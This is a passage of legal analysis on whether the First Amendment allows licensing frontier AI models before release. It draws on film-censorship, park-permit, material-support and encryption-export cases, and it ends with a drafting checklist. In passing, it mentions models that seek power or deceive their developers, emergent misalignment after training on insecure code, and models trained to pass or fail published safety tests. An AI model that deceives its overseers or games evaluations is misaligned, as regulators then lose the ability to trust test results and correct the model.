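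If no category fits, the agency is suppressing protected speech. Because the refusal depends on content, it would have to survive at least strict scrutiny, and perhaps Stewart's standard too. The Supreme Court has not settled which test would apply to a model licence.

Refusing to license a model is also harder to defend than refusing to license a film. A film board ruled on one finished work, and courts decide whether a work is obscene by considering it as a whole. A frontier model can produce an almost unlimited range of text, most of it harmless, and a refusal keeps all of it from the public. With hosted access, the developer can block dangerous answers and leave the rest available, so a judge would ask why the agency did not accept that instead of refusing the license. Users can remove these blocks from an open-weight model, which gives the agency a better reason to refuse the whole release.

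### Can a capability test work like a park permit?

The easiest test for the government to meet comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about rallies for legal marijuana. The campaigners argued that Chicago, like Maryland's film board, should have to go to court whenever it refused a permit, and that its ordinance should set a deadline for judicial review. Justice Antonin Scalia rejected both arguments. He described film licensing as "subject-matter censorship", whereas Chicago was coordinating the use of limited park space.

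Chicago still had to limit its officials' discretion. Scalia approved the ordinance because the grounds for refusal were "reasonably specific and objective", and because officials had to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal. An unsuccessful applicant could appeal to the head of the park district and then go to a state court. Scalia added that waiving the rules for favoured speakers would be unconstitutional, but that courts could deal with this if a pattern appeared.

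One of the city's thirteen grounds for refusing a permit is especially useful to defenders of AI licensing. It covers events that would present "an unreasonable danger to the health or safety" of the applicant, park users, staff or the public. Scalia also quoted an earlier opinion that contrasted the power to censor a speech with a power limited to "considerations of public safety and the like". Government lawyers could argue that a model with dangerous capabilities is a safety hazard in the same sense as a badly planned rally.

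The comparison depends on whether the danger comes from the content of the speech. A crowd can crush people or damage a lawn no matter what the speaker says. Whether a model's danger is also independent of the content of its output depends on which capability the agency tests.

Suppose the agency asks a model a hundred questions about growing, altering and spreading a dangerous virus. Biologists score the answers, and the agency refuses a licence if the answers would bring a novice much closer to a weapon. The danger arises because a person could read, understand and follow the answers. The agency would not refuse a licence over equally good answers about baking, so its decision depends on what the answers say.

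The U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) makes it difficult to call this test content-neutral. A federal statute made it a crime to knowingly give "material support", including training and expert advice, to a foreign terrorist organisation. Several American groups and two citizens wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the State Department had listed as such an organisation, to use international law peacefully and to petition the United Nations. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct and deserved only intermediate scrutiny. Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed, because whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they said. The statute barred speech that taught a "specific skill" or drew on "specialized knowledge" but allowed speech that conveyed general knowledge.

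A bioweapons test draws nearly the same line, because its purpose is to separate models that offer specialised knowledge of weapons from models that offer only general knowledge of biology. The government could answer that an official sometimes has to read speech to apply a neutral rule. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court treated a rule about billboards as content-neutral even though an inspector had to read a sign to see whether it advertised something on the same property. But the inspector checked a sign's relation to its location, while the biologists would judge the substance of the answers, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny.

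Now suppose that examiners give the model control of a computer and tell it to break into a sealed copy of a company's network. The agency refuses a licence if the model takes over the main server without human help. An automatic script can record whether that happened without anyone reading what the model wrote. The harm also doesn't depend on persuading or teaching anyone, since the model's commands go straight to other machines. In *Holder*, the statute covered the plaintiffs because they wanted to communicate a message. The cyberattack test would instead measure what the model does to a network, so the government has a serious argument that the test is content-neutral.

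Several software cases support that argument. Mark and Scher point out that courts have often upheld restrictions on code because those restrictions targeted what the code does. In 2022, for example, a federal appeals court considered a challenge to the law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The court accepted that the law might incidentally make some things harder to express in code, but found that "expressive activity is not the statute's target". However, that law covers particular tools for a particular task, while refusing to license a frontier model would block its use as a chatbot as well as its use as a hacking agent.

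Like the biology questions, the cyberattack test would depend on content if the agency asked the model to explain a software flaw to a student and refused a licence because the explanation was too good. Drafters who want to rely on *Thomas* should therefore limit the test to attacks that the model carries out itself. They should also let the agency license the model without the features that make such attacks possible, where technically feasible. Otherwise a refusal might burden more speech than intermediate scrutiny allows.

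Even a well-designed cyberattack test would differ from Chicago's ordinance. Chicago was managing its own property, and a group that lost one date could ask for another. A developer whose model fails has no other place to release it. Chicago's rule also covered every large event, while a law on frontier models would single out systems that mostly produce text. Scalia distinguished *FW/PBS*, the Dallas case in which the Court had required some of the Freedman safeguards, because Dallas's scheme targeted sexually explicit speech. A court could use that distinction to require some safeguards from an AI agency even if the agency's grounds for refusal were neutral.

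Judges have little experience choosing a constitutional test for AI laws. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that he still examined the law fairly closely and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. Compelled disclosure is a much milder burden than a ban on release, so a developer challenging a licence could expect a judge to look at least as closely.

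### Mark and Scher's defence of licensing

Mark and Scher argue that a licensing scheme can be constitutional however a court classifies it. They call an outright ban on publishing something, such as an order to keep AI research secret, a "classic" prior restraint, which must meet Stewart's standard. They think a licence need not meet that standard as long as its procedures are sound and the government has to justify refusals.

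They also argue that safety testing is not censorship in the ordinary sense, because examiners look for behaviour such as seeking power, deceiving developers or helping with weapons. They contrast this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. In their view, stopping a model from giving bioweapon instructions is closer to banning conduct than speech. If courts accept that, the licence faces intermediate scrutiny. Judges have counted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing a catastrophe should easily qualify.

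Mark and Scher concede a "legitimate chance" that a court will find text-based safety tests content-based, but they use *Holder* to argue that a licence could survive even then. The Court upheld the ban on training and advice without proof that either group involved was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a future and somewhat speculative harm can support a compelling interest, so the government would have to prove less than Stewart demanded. The Court also reasoned that peaceful help can free a terrorist group's own resources for violence, and Mark and Scher argue that an open-weight model could similarly give dangerous people skills they would otherwise lack. They expect the argument to work better for biological weapons than for the loss of human control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

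Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court does not require narrow tailoring to be perfect. They suggest that an agency base its tests on the risk categories that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already use, which would help the agency show that it was targeting specific dangers. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a summary of the same project, Mark (2025) calls the analysis "a starting point for future work".

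*Holder* helps the government most in how it treats evidence. Congress had found that any contribution to a foreign terrorist organisation helps its crimes, and the State Department supported this in an affidavit. Roberts gave weight to both views because, on national security, the government must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". That description fits the evidence on AI and bioweapons well. But Roberts deferred only on facts, and he said expressly that the Court does not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment.

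*Holder* is much weaker support for a licence than for a criminal law. The statute punished people for giving material support but did not require them to submit their teaching to an official first. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White wrote that he would have no difficulty upholding convictions "on facts that would not justify" a prior restraint. Proof that was good enough for the criminal ban in *Holder* might therefore be too weak for a release licence. Mark and Scher are right that strict scrutiny is less demanding than Justice Stewart's test, but they need to explain why a court should apply only strict scrutiny when the law also operates as a prior restraint.

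They could find part of a reason in a footnote to White's opinion, where he observed that federal agencies routinely order employers and businesses to stop certain practices, and that these orders often limit what people may say. He thought this quite different from stopping a newspaper from reporting on the government. A company selling access to a chatbot may look more like those businesses than like the *Times*. But the labour orders he described follow a finding that an employer has threatened or coerced its workers, while a developer applying for a licence has done nothing wrong.

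The developer's independence also makes *Holder* hard to apply to a release licence. Roberts stressed that the statute covered only speech directed to foreign terrorist groups or coordinated with them, and left everyone free to speak about them independently. He added that the Court was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the government showed that the speech helped terrorists. A developer who publishes a model for the whole world acts independently of any terrorist who later downloads it. *Holder* would fit a law against knowingly supplying a model to a listed group far better.

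A licensing requirement might also fail the narrow tailoring test. It would delay every frontier model to catch the few that fail, and each refusal would suppress much harmless speech. It could also be too narrow if anyone could already download a similar model from abroad. Justice White doubted that an injunction would achieve much once many unauthorised people had access to the Pentagon Papers, and a judge could have the same doubt about an American licence. The agency would need evidence that the new model adds a real danger beyond those posed by models already available.

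Mark and Scher also acknowledge that an agency interested only in viruses might push developers into changing what their models say about politics. Developers don't fully understand how training changes a model. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, and safety training can worsen a model's political biases. Mark and Scher answer that the purpose would still be to prevent catastrophe, and that better understanding of training should reduce the side effects. That is a fair answer to a charge of deliberate censorship, but it helps less with narrow tailoring, because a court would also count speech the agency suppressed by accident.

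The conclusion that courts will "likely" permit licensing is therefore too confident for a scheme that refuses models because of what they can teach people, though it is more plausible for one based on what a model does on its own. The table below gives the most likely test for each kind of scheme. If a statute contains several grounds for refusal, a court could apply a different test to each.

| Type of scheme | Most likely test | What the government would need |
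|---|---|---|
| An official or judge blocks a named model without a statute | Heavy presumption, with the missing statute as a separate objection | Legal authority, and proof close to Stewart's standard |
| A judge blocks a named model under a specific Act | Heavy presumption | Similar proof, with some deference to Congress's findings of fact |
| The agency refuses models built to produce unprotected material, such as obscenity | The film licensing cases | Proof that the material is unprotected, and the Freedman safeguards |
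| The agency refuses models for what they can explain to people, as in the bioweapons test | Strict scrutiny, possibly Stewart's standard as well | A proven and serious danger, no narrower remedy, and the Freedman safeguards |
| The agency refuses models for attacks they carry out without a human reader, as in the cyberattack test | Disputed, but intermediate scrutiny under *Thomas* is plausible | Clear standards, judicial review, and no substantial excess burden on speech |
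| The agency checks only matters unrelated to outputs, such as protection of the weights against theft | Intermediate scrutiny under *Thomas* | Clear standards and judicial review |
| The agency may refuse any model "in the public interest" | Probably invalid under *Lakewood* before a court reaches the other tests | A new statute with definite grounds for refusal |
| A criminal law forbids knowingly supplying a model to a listed foreign terrorist group | Strict scrutiny as in *Holder*, without the rule against prior restraint | Evidence that such help furthers terrorism |

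## Checking the safeguards that Freedman requires

A content-based release licence would need the Freedman safeguards, which come from a test case. In 1962, when only four states and a few cities still censored films, the Baltimore theatre owner Ronald Freedman and the Times Film Company decided to challenge Maryland's law. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Freedman v. Maryland*, Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak*, an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution of 1916, without submitting it to the State Board of Censors.

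Maryland conceded that the film met its standards and that the board would have licensed it. The state's courts convicted Freedman anyway.

### What was wrong with Maryland's procedure

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Freedman argued that Maryland's film licensing procedure would suppress protected films through delay and expense. He could not argue that film licensing was always unconstitutional, because the Court had rejected that argument in a Chicago case four years earlier. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, agreed with Freedman and reversed his conviction. If the state censorship board rejected a film, the exhibitor had to sue and persuade the judges that the First Amendment protected it. He could not show the film until he won, and no rule required the courts to decide quickly. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took,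 the first ruling took four months and final vindication took six.

Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in all three reported cases. Brennan cited this record as a sign that censors are less sensitive to free speech than judges. The record doesn't show how many other films the board wrongly rejected without anyone appealing.

Like the newspaper in *Lakewood*, Freedman could challenge the whole licensing scheme even though he had never applied for a licence. An AI developer could also bring such a challenge, but it would be risky to release a model first and raise the Constitution as a defence, as Freedman did. A developer would more likely sue before releasing anything.

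Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black would have gone further and abolished film censorship, "no matter how speedy".

### How long may the agency take?

Brennan worried that an exhibitor might win only after the best time to show his film had passed. He therefore required the censor to issue a licence or go to court within "a specified brief period". Any restraint before the court's final ruling could only preserve the status quo for the shortest fixed time compatible with a sound decision.

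Brennan did not specify a number of days. He offered a New York law on obscene books as a model. Under that law, a judge held a hearing one day after the parties completed their pleadings and ruled within two days of the hearing's end. The books stayed on sale until the judge ruled.

Chicago's film ordinance set a deadline for nearly every step. The police had three days to inspect a film and three more to decide. After a refusal, the exhibitor had seven days to appeal to a board, which had fifteen days to watch the film and another fifteen to hold a hearing. If the board also refused, it had to sue within ten days of the hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968) that the total of 50 to 57 days before the city went to court was too long, though no single step looks slow. An AI bill could fail the same way if it gave separate periods to the examiners, an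 internal appeal panel and other departments.

The Court allowed the government more time at the border. In October 1969 customs agents seized 37 photographs from the luggage of Milton Luros, who planned to use some or all of them in an edition of the *Kama Sutra*. The customs law required the government to go to court but set no deadline. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), Justice Byron White found earlier cases in which the government had waited 40 days or six months to sue, and others in which the courts had taken up to seven months to finish. He also found many in which the government had sued within 14 days and the court had ruled within 60 days after that. He read those two limits into the law. He thought a total of 74 days was not too long for importers, who already face a lengthy import process. Delay that the owner caused did not count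 toward the limits.

The useful benchmarks for an AI agency are the 14 days that White allowed before a lawsuit and the 50 to 57 days that Chicago took. No court has set the limit for a frontier model. White warned that the limit could vary with context and might differ between a film censor and a customs officer. A developer that plans a release months ahead is somewhat like an importer, but its model loses value faster than most imported goods.

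White's opinion also warns drafters against vague deadlines. The government had pointed to other customs provisions that told officials to act "immediately" and "forthwith". White replied that these words did not set adequate time limits, and that the provisions did not require a prompt court decision either. He could write specific deadlines into the statute himself because Congress had plainly wanted speed and had already sent these disputes to court. Earlier that year, the Court had refused to repair a postal censorship law that gave officials no authority to seek a judge's ruling. Black thought that even the customs repair was a "seizure of legislative power", and he noted that the government had met White's new 14-day limit with only one day to spare. A bill that lets an agency refuse a model on its own authority, and leaves the developer to appeal, looks more like the postal law than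 the customs law.

A deadline can also fail to prevent delay. Dallas required its police chief to approve a licence for a sexually oriented business within 30 days, but only if the health department, the fire department and the building official had approved the premises, and they had no deadline. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor concluded that this let the city postpone a licence indefinitely. An AI agency could do the same if its deadline were paused while an outside laboratory ran tests, or began to run only when the agency declared an application complete.

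An agency also cannot rely on a reputation for speed. North Carolina made professional fundraisers wait for a licence before asking anyone for money, while volunteers could begin as soon as they applied. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the requirement because the state had set no deadline for deciding applications. The state argued that it had always issued licences quickly, but its record came from years when fundraisers could work while they waited. Under the new law, "delay compels the speaker's silence". For the same reason, a federal testing centre's speed in voluntary tests, when developers can release their models without waiting, would prove little about how quickly it would issue licences. The Court noted that no regulation had supplied a deadline, which suggests that a binding regulation might be enough.

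*Riley* also rules out an argument governments may make, that AI companies have weaker speech rights because they sell access to their models. The fundraisers in *Riley* were paid to speak, and the Court held that payment did not reduce their rights. A developer's claim to be speaking may be weak, but charging for access doesn't weaken it further.

### Who must sue, and who must prove the case?

Brennan made the censor go to court because an exhibitor may not think one film is worth a long lawsuit, and a distributor could skip Maryland and still show the film in most of the country. If nobody sues, the censor's decision becomes final without a judge reviewing it. The censor also had to prove in court that the First Amendment did not protect the film.

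The justices later disagreed about how far this rule extends. *Procedural Safeguards Against Censorship*, a law review note, observes that six of them voted to strike down the Dallas scheme but agreed on little else. O'Connor, writing for three justices, required a deadline and prompt court review but let the city leave the lawsuit and the burden of proof to the applicant. She reasoned that Dallas officials checked a business's general qualifications and did not judge what it sold, and that an owner whose whole business depended on the licence had every incentive to sue.

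Brennan, also writing for three, would have required all the safeguards. He pointed out that in *Riley* the Court had required North Carolina to issue a licence or go to court, even though its officials did not judge what the fundraisers said and the fundraisers' livelihoods were at stake. He thought the danger was in silencing a speaker, whatever the official reason, and that the law should "err, if we must, on the side of speech". White and Chief Justice William Rehnquist thought none of the safeguards applied, because the ordinance was more like a parade permit requirement. The Court has since treated O'Connor's opinion as the rule for adult businesses.

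O'Connor's first reason distinguishes fairly well between two kinds of AI licensing decision. If the agency refuses a model because its answers would help someone make a weapon, officials are judging particular expressive material, as Maryland's board did, and the government should have to sue and prove its case. If the agency checks only whether a company guards its weights against theft, the check resembles Dallas's review of general qualifications, and the company can probably be required to bring the suit.

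Her second reason is harder to apply. A company that has spent a fortune on a model has a strong incentive to fight a refusal. But a university group that publishes weights for free may earn nothing, and its position is closer to that of an exhibitor with one film. Even a rich company may hesitate to sue the agency that will judge its next model. Users who want the model cannot control whether the developer sues.

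Mark and Scher would make the government justify its refusals, but they leave out its duty to start the lawsuit, and the approval systems they draw on make the applicant prove safety. A bill could partly reconcile the two burdens by requiring the developer to hand over test results and give examiners access to the model, as Maryland could require an exhibitor to hand over a film. To refuse approval, the agency would then have to prove the danger. A clause that lets "any aggrieved applicant" seek review, common in regulatory laws, would not satisfy *Freedman* because it leaves the applicant to start the lawsuit.

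### A prompt decision from a judge

Under *Freedman*, only a judge can impose a final restraint, and only after hearing both sides. The judge must also rule promptly, because an exhibitor may give up on a film while waiting for a ruling on the refusal to license it, even if the temporary restraint has expired.

Chicago had tried to satisfy this requirement with a court rule that gave film cases priority and a hearing within five days of the exhibitor's answer. The rule set no deadline for the ruling. The trial judge in *Teitel* also said he would have the rule changed, because he thought looking after people with "broken heads and fractured legs" was more important. The Supreme Court held that Chicago had not assured a prompt decision.

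*City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004) is more helpful to governments. A company opened an adult bookshop in Littleton, Colorado, within 500 feet of a church and a day-care centre, which the zoning rules prohibited. It then sued without applying for a licence. City officials typically had about 40 days to decide an application, and the city argued that it owed a rejected applicant only prompt access to a court. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and required a prompt court decision as well, since a court that accepts a case quickly can still delay deciding it. But the city won because Colorado's ordinary court procedures were good enough for this kind of licence.

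Justice Stephen Breyer explained that judges could speed up urgent cases and that nobody had shown they would refuse to. The city could deny a license on eight grounds, such as the applicant being underage, owing taxes or lying on the application. Officials and judges could apply these grounds easily, and none concerned the content of the books. Even if one shop failed to qualify, another would probably sell the same books.

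A licence that depended only on objective security measures might fit this reasoning, but one that depended on a model's answers would not. Judging the answers takes expertise, which would slow the court case. A refusal would also keep the model off the market completely, because no other seller could offer it. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote separately that under a censorship system the "mere possibility of promptness is emphatically insufficient". Breyer's majority opinion also distinguished Littleton's licence from censorship of content.

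The judge must also decide the case independently. Federal courts usually review an agency's action on the agency's own record and ask whether it was reasonable. When the evidence is technical, that approach can in practice leave the decision to the agency. It would probably not satisfy *Freedman* when the refusal of a license depends on content, because the government would no longer have to persuade the judge that it was right. A careful bill would let the judge hear witnesses and decide the facts anew.

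### Definite standards

Fast procedures do not help an applicant much if the official may refuse for almost any reason. On Good Friday 1963, three Black ministers, including Fred Shuttlesworth, led 52 people out of a church in Birmingham, Alabama, to protest the denial of civil rights. They walked four blocks on the pavement, mostly two abreast, and obeyed the traffic signals. The police arrested them for marching without a permit.

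Birmingham's commission could refuse a permit whenever it thought that "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required it. When Shuttlesworth's representative asked for one, Commissioner Connor replied, "I will picket you over to the City Jail". In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Shuttlesworth's conviction because a law that requires a licence to speak must have "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

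By then Alabama's highest court had reinterpreted the ordinance as an ordinary traffic rule, which Justice Potter Stewart called "a remarkable job of plastic surgery". But the court did this more than four years after the march, and in 1963 the city had enforced the ordinance as written. An AI agency that refused to license a model under a vague law could expect similar trouble defending its refusal if it published narrower guidance only after the developer sued.

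This requirement is separate from the timetable and the burden of proof, and it also applies to content-neutral licences. Comparing two possible standards for an AI bill shows its effect. Under the first, a developer gets a licence if its model poses "no unreasonable risk" to public safety. Under the second, the agency must refuse a licence if the model takes over the main server of a test network in at least 20 of 100 attempts, and must otherwise grant it.

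Supporters of the "no unreasonable risk" standard can cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, where the Court accepted a permit rule with similar wording. But park officials can judge the risk of a planned rally from the size of the site, the number of exits and many earlier events. An official reviewing an AI model has much less evidence. One might reject a model over a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, while another might accept a larger risk because the model would speed up medical research. A judge could not easily tell whether a refusal came from caution or from a grudge. The word "unreasonable" also gives the agency room to weigh a model's dangers against the value of the speech it can produce, a judgment that the First Amendment normally bars officials from making.

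The numerical standard is much easier to check, because a judge can count the successful attempts. But a score depends on the tools the examiners give the model, the instructions they write and how long they let it work. If the agency may choose these after seeing the model, it regains much of the discretion that the numerical standard removed.

Chance also affects the result. If the attempts are independent, a model with a long-run success rate of 15% would reach 20 successes in about one test out of ten and lose its licence. A model with a rate of 25% would stay below 20 and pass about as often. If the agency could run the test three times and count only the worst result, it would reject the 15% model more than a quarter of the time. The bill should therefore specify how many attempts count and when anyone may demand a new test.

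The burden of proof also affects how many successes the government needs to observe before it can refuse a model. Suppose it must show that the model's true success rate is above 20%, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a model exactly at that limit. It would then need 28 successes in 100 attempts, not 20. A bill that sets a pass mark without specifying how certain the agency must be leaves part of the burden of proof undecided.

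If the agency publishes a test, developers can train a model to do well or badly on it. The agency could instead publish the method, the scoring and the pass mark but keep the individual tasks secret. In a dispute, the developer's experts and the judge would still need to see the tasks.

The one good argument left for the vaguer standard is that a new model may be dangerous in a way that no published test covers. Mark and Scher want the agency to have flexible rulemaking powers partly for this reason. The agency can use them to add tests for later applications without much constitutional difficulty. But if it could invent a ground for refusal after seeing a particular model, the published tests would no longer limit it.

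### Where AI testing strains the safeguards

Maryland's censors could watch a film in an evening. Testing a frontier model takes longer, especially if examiners have to find ways around its refusals or measure how much it helps volunteers in a laboratory. If an agency needed eight weeks to find out whether it had grounds to sue, it would take about as long as Chicago did in *Teitel*.

*Freedman* offers a partial solution. Brennan noted that exhibitors schedule films well in advance, and suggested that a state could let them submit a film early enough for the courts to finish before opening night. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote similarly in *Shuttlesworth* that a city may require early applications for parades but must then handle them quickly. An AI developer could likewise submit a nearly finished model while its own staff completed the safety work. Early submission is less useful if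 the last weeks of training change the model's abilities, because the agency will have tested a slightly different model from the one the developer releases. And if the law forces a developer to hold back a finished model to apply early, the waiting period is part of the restraint.

Experts may also agree on a test score but disagree about what it means. One biologist may think that a model's answers would save a novice months of work, while another thinks that the novice would still fail in the laboratory. Where the government bears the burden of proof, a judge who finds them equally convincing has to allow the release. That result will alarm anyone who thinks that a wrongful approval could kill thousands of people, while a wrongful refusal would only prevent some sales and some speech. Congress can respond by paying for better evidence, and judges can appoint neutral experts. Shifting the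 burden to the developer would be cheaper, but in a content-based scheme it would remove one of the main protections in *Freedman*.

Some of the best evidence may be classified. The government might know from intelligence that a terrorist group is trying to use a certain kind of model, or might not want to reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Mark and Scher describe the same difficulty in prosecutions for leaks, where officials often avoid a trial because it could expose more secrets. If the government has to sue and decides it cannot show its evidence, it loses and the developer may release the model. Secrecy helps the agency if the developer has to sue, because the developer cannot answer evidence it has never seen.

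Congress has created a procedure for classified evidence in criminal trials, which can include giving the defence a summary instead of the original document. A licence dispute is a civil case, so a licensing bill would need its own rules. It could let lawyers and experts with security clearances see the evidence on the developer's behalf. *Freedman* requires an adversary hearing, and a judge reading the government's file alone would not meet that requirement.

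Frequent updates multiply these delays. A film is finished when it reaches the censor, but developers keep changing hosted models after release. If the agency took 30 days to approve each version and the developer improved its model every month, users would always be a month behind, and a fix for a dangerous fault would wait as long as any other change. Exempting all updates would let a developer get approval for a weak model and then replace it with a strong one. The bill has to define which changes need a new licence as precisely as the grounds for refusal, because a term like "significant modification" would let the agency decide case by case.

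The agency may also fail to respond. If silence counts as a refusal, officials can suppress a model by ignoring the application, leaving a judge no stated reasons to review. If the bill sets a deadline but doesn't say what happens when the agency misses it, the developer must sue just to get an answer, even though Freedman puts the burden of going to court on the government. A content-based scheme therefore has to let the developer release the model when the deadline passes, unless the government has gone to court.

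That rule carries a serious risk for open weights, because a backlog or a government shutdown could lead to the release of a dangerous model that nobody can recall. To prevent this, the agency can sue before it finishes its review, using the evidence it has, and ask the judge for a restraint of fixed length. If it has no evidence when it sues, it would be asking the court to keep a model from the public on suspicion alone.

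### A checklist for any licensing bill

These questions test a bill's standards and procedures. They do not test whether its grounds for refusal are constitutional, which is a separate matter.

For every release licence that restrains speech:

1. Does the bill list every ground for refusal, and must the agency approve a model if none applies? Phrases such as "in the public interest" fail.
2. Could a judge use the published standard to tell whether the agency decided correctly? A general test of "unreasonable risk" needs definite criteria to support it.
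3. Does the agency fix the test conditions, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the rules for retesting before it sees the model?
4. Must the agency explain a refusal in writing, and can the developer take it to court?

For a licence that singles out models or businesses because they deal in speech, even if the grounds for refusal are neutral:

5. Does every step have a deadline in days, including work by outside laboratories and other departments? Words such as "promptly" are not enough, and neither is an agency's record of speed.
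6. Will a court decide promptly, as well as accept the case promptly? Ordinary procedures may do if the grounds are simple and objective.

For a licence that depends on what a model's outputs say:

7. Must the agency either grant the licence or sue within a brief period? The Supreme Court has accepted 14 days for imports and rejected 50 to 57 for films.
8. May the developer release the model if the agency does neither?
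9. Does the government have to prove its case to a judge who decides the facts independently?
10. Does any temporary restraint end on a fixed date, and does the court have a deadline for its final ruling? The limit for imports was 60 days after the government sued.
11. Can the developer, or someone with a security clearance acting for it, see and answer all the evidence?
12. Does the bill define which updates need a new licence, and do the same protections apply to them?

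## The closest precedent, export licences for encryption code

American courts have already ruled on a requirement to get permission before releasing software. For much of the 1990s, anyone who wanted to post strong encryption code on the internet, even from home, needed an export licence. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and American intelligence agencies did not want their foreign targets to have it. The lawsuits over these licences are the closest precedent for a dispute over an AI release licence, but they settled less than people often suppose.

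### A warning from the government's own lawyers

The licences began under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on arms exports. The rules covered weapons and technical information about them, and the department classed encryption as a weapon. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, warned President Carter's science adviser that using the rules to restrict information about encryption was unconstitutional. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the opinion found that the rules placed a prior restraint "without meaningful safeguards" on the cryptographic ideas of scientists and mathematicians who worked without government support or supervision.

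The office thought licensing could be fixed. It recalled in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) that the State Department could define its grounds for refusal more precisely, and that the government could take on the burden of getting prompt court review whenever it blocked a communication. A content-based AI licence would need much the same changes.

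By 1981 the State Department wanted to narrow the rules, so the office had to say which exporters the government could require to get a licence. It relied on the case of Edler Industries, an American aerospace firm that had agreed to give a French company technical help. Edler went ahead after the department refused it a licence and was convicted, but a federal appeals court read the rules more narrowly and ordered a new trial. The court still accepted that the government could require a licence for such help if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the foreign firm intended a prohibited use. The office agreed, because the information was part of a deal with a particular manufacturer. It considered a licence requirement presumptively unconstitutional for a speaker who had no foreign partner and merely had reason to believe that someone might take the information abroad and use it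 to make arms.

This distinction helps developers who publish weights, since they usually do not know who will download them. A company that offers hosted access has an account for each customer, and often a contract. The government could therefore defend requiring a licence to serve a foreign weapons laboratory much more easily than requiring one to serve the public.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), the office raised similar objections to another draft. The State Department had offered to exempt some exporters in writing, but the office replied that requiring a written exemption was as much a prior restraint as requiring a licence. It also said it could not imagine how the government could lawfully stop people from exporting information that was already public. If model weights count as such information, an order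 against exporting a model that thousands of people have already copied would be very hard to defend. However, the office's opinions do not bind courts, and the State Department continued to require export licences for encryption.

### Printed code and code on a disk

In December 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Under the new rules, as Judge Betty Fletcher described them in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a person "exported" encryption software by putting it on any website that foreigners could reach, unless he took adequate precautions to keep them out. The rules exempted other software that was publicly available, came from basic research or was already on sale abroad, but these exemptions did not cover encryption software.

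Anyone could send a printed book containing an encryption program abroad without a licence, but exporting the same program on a floppy disk or CD-ROM required one. The government kept the option of restricting printed code that a reader could easily scan into a computer.

Officials reviewed applications "case-by-case" to decide whether each export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the matter to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time", but they could not challenge the final decision in court.

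### Bernstein and his four pages of code

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code, the version that programmers write and read, filled fewer than four printed pages. Snuffle could not encrypt anything until someone added a one-way hash function, a common component that turns data into a short code that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein left the hash function out partly to make a political point. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, and he wanted to show how easily a programmer could build encryption from a hash function.

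Bernstein submitted his encryption code, Snuffle, to the State Department in June 1992, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department replied that he needed a licence for the source code, his academic paper about it and a set of instructions in English. It cleared the paper only in June 1995, after he sued.

Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the State Department's licensing requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. In August 1997 she also ruled against the Commerce Department's rules, objecting that they treated encryption differently from other software.

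Bernstein still could not publish freely. Patel suspended most of her order during the government's appeal but let him post Snuffle itself. Two weeks later the appeals court suspended that permission too, without giving reasons, according to an index of the case by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2003), a digital rights group that backed the lawsuit. By then, five years had passed since his first request. An AI developer who won at trial could likewise have to wait through an appeal, and few models stay at the frontier that long.

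The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in May 1999. Judge Fletcher began with *Lakewood* and asked whether officials had too much discretion and whether the rules were closely enough connected to expression. She readily found too much discretion, because a standard of national security and foreign policy interests was "little better than no constraint at all". The government's promise that officials would not discriminate was irrelevant.

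The connection to expression was harder to establish. Bernstein had submitted statements from cryptographers and programmers who used source code to explain methods precisely and to let colleagues test them. Fletcher compared this to the way economists use graphs. The government offered no contrary evidence, but argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly, without informing anyone. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until a compiler translates it into object code, which is meant for machines. More fundamentally, she rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes constitutional protection. She noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech. Her example is more relevant now that people direct AI systems in ordinary English.

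Fletcher also rejected the comparison with building permits, because the rules regularly subjected scientific expression to official review. Software vendors had told the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, that they had "considerable incentive" to keep quiet about their dissatisfaction with the licensing process. Frontier developers would have the same incentive.

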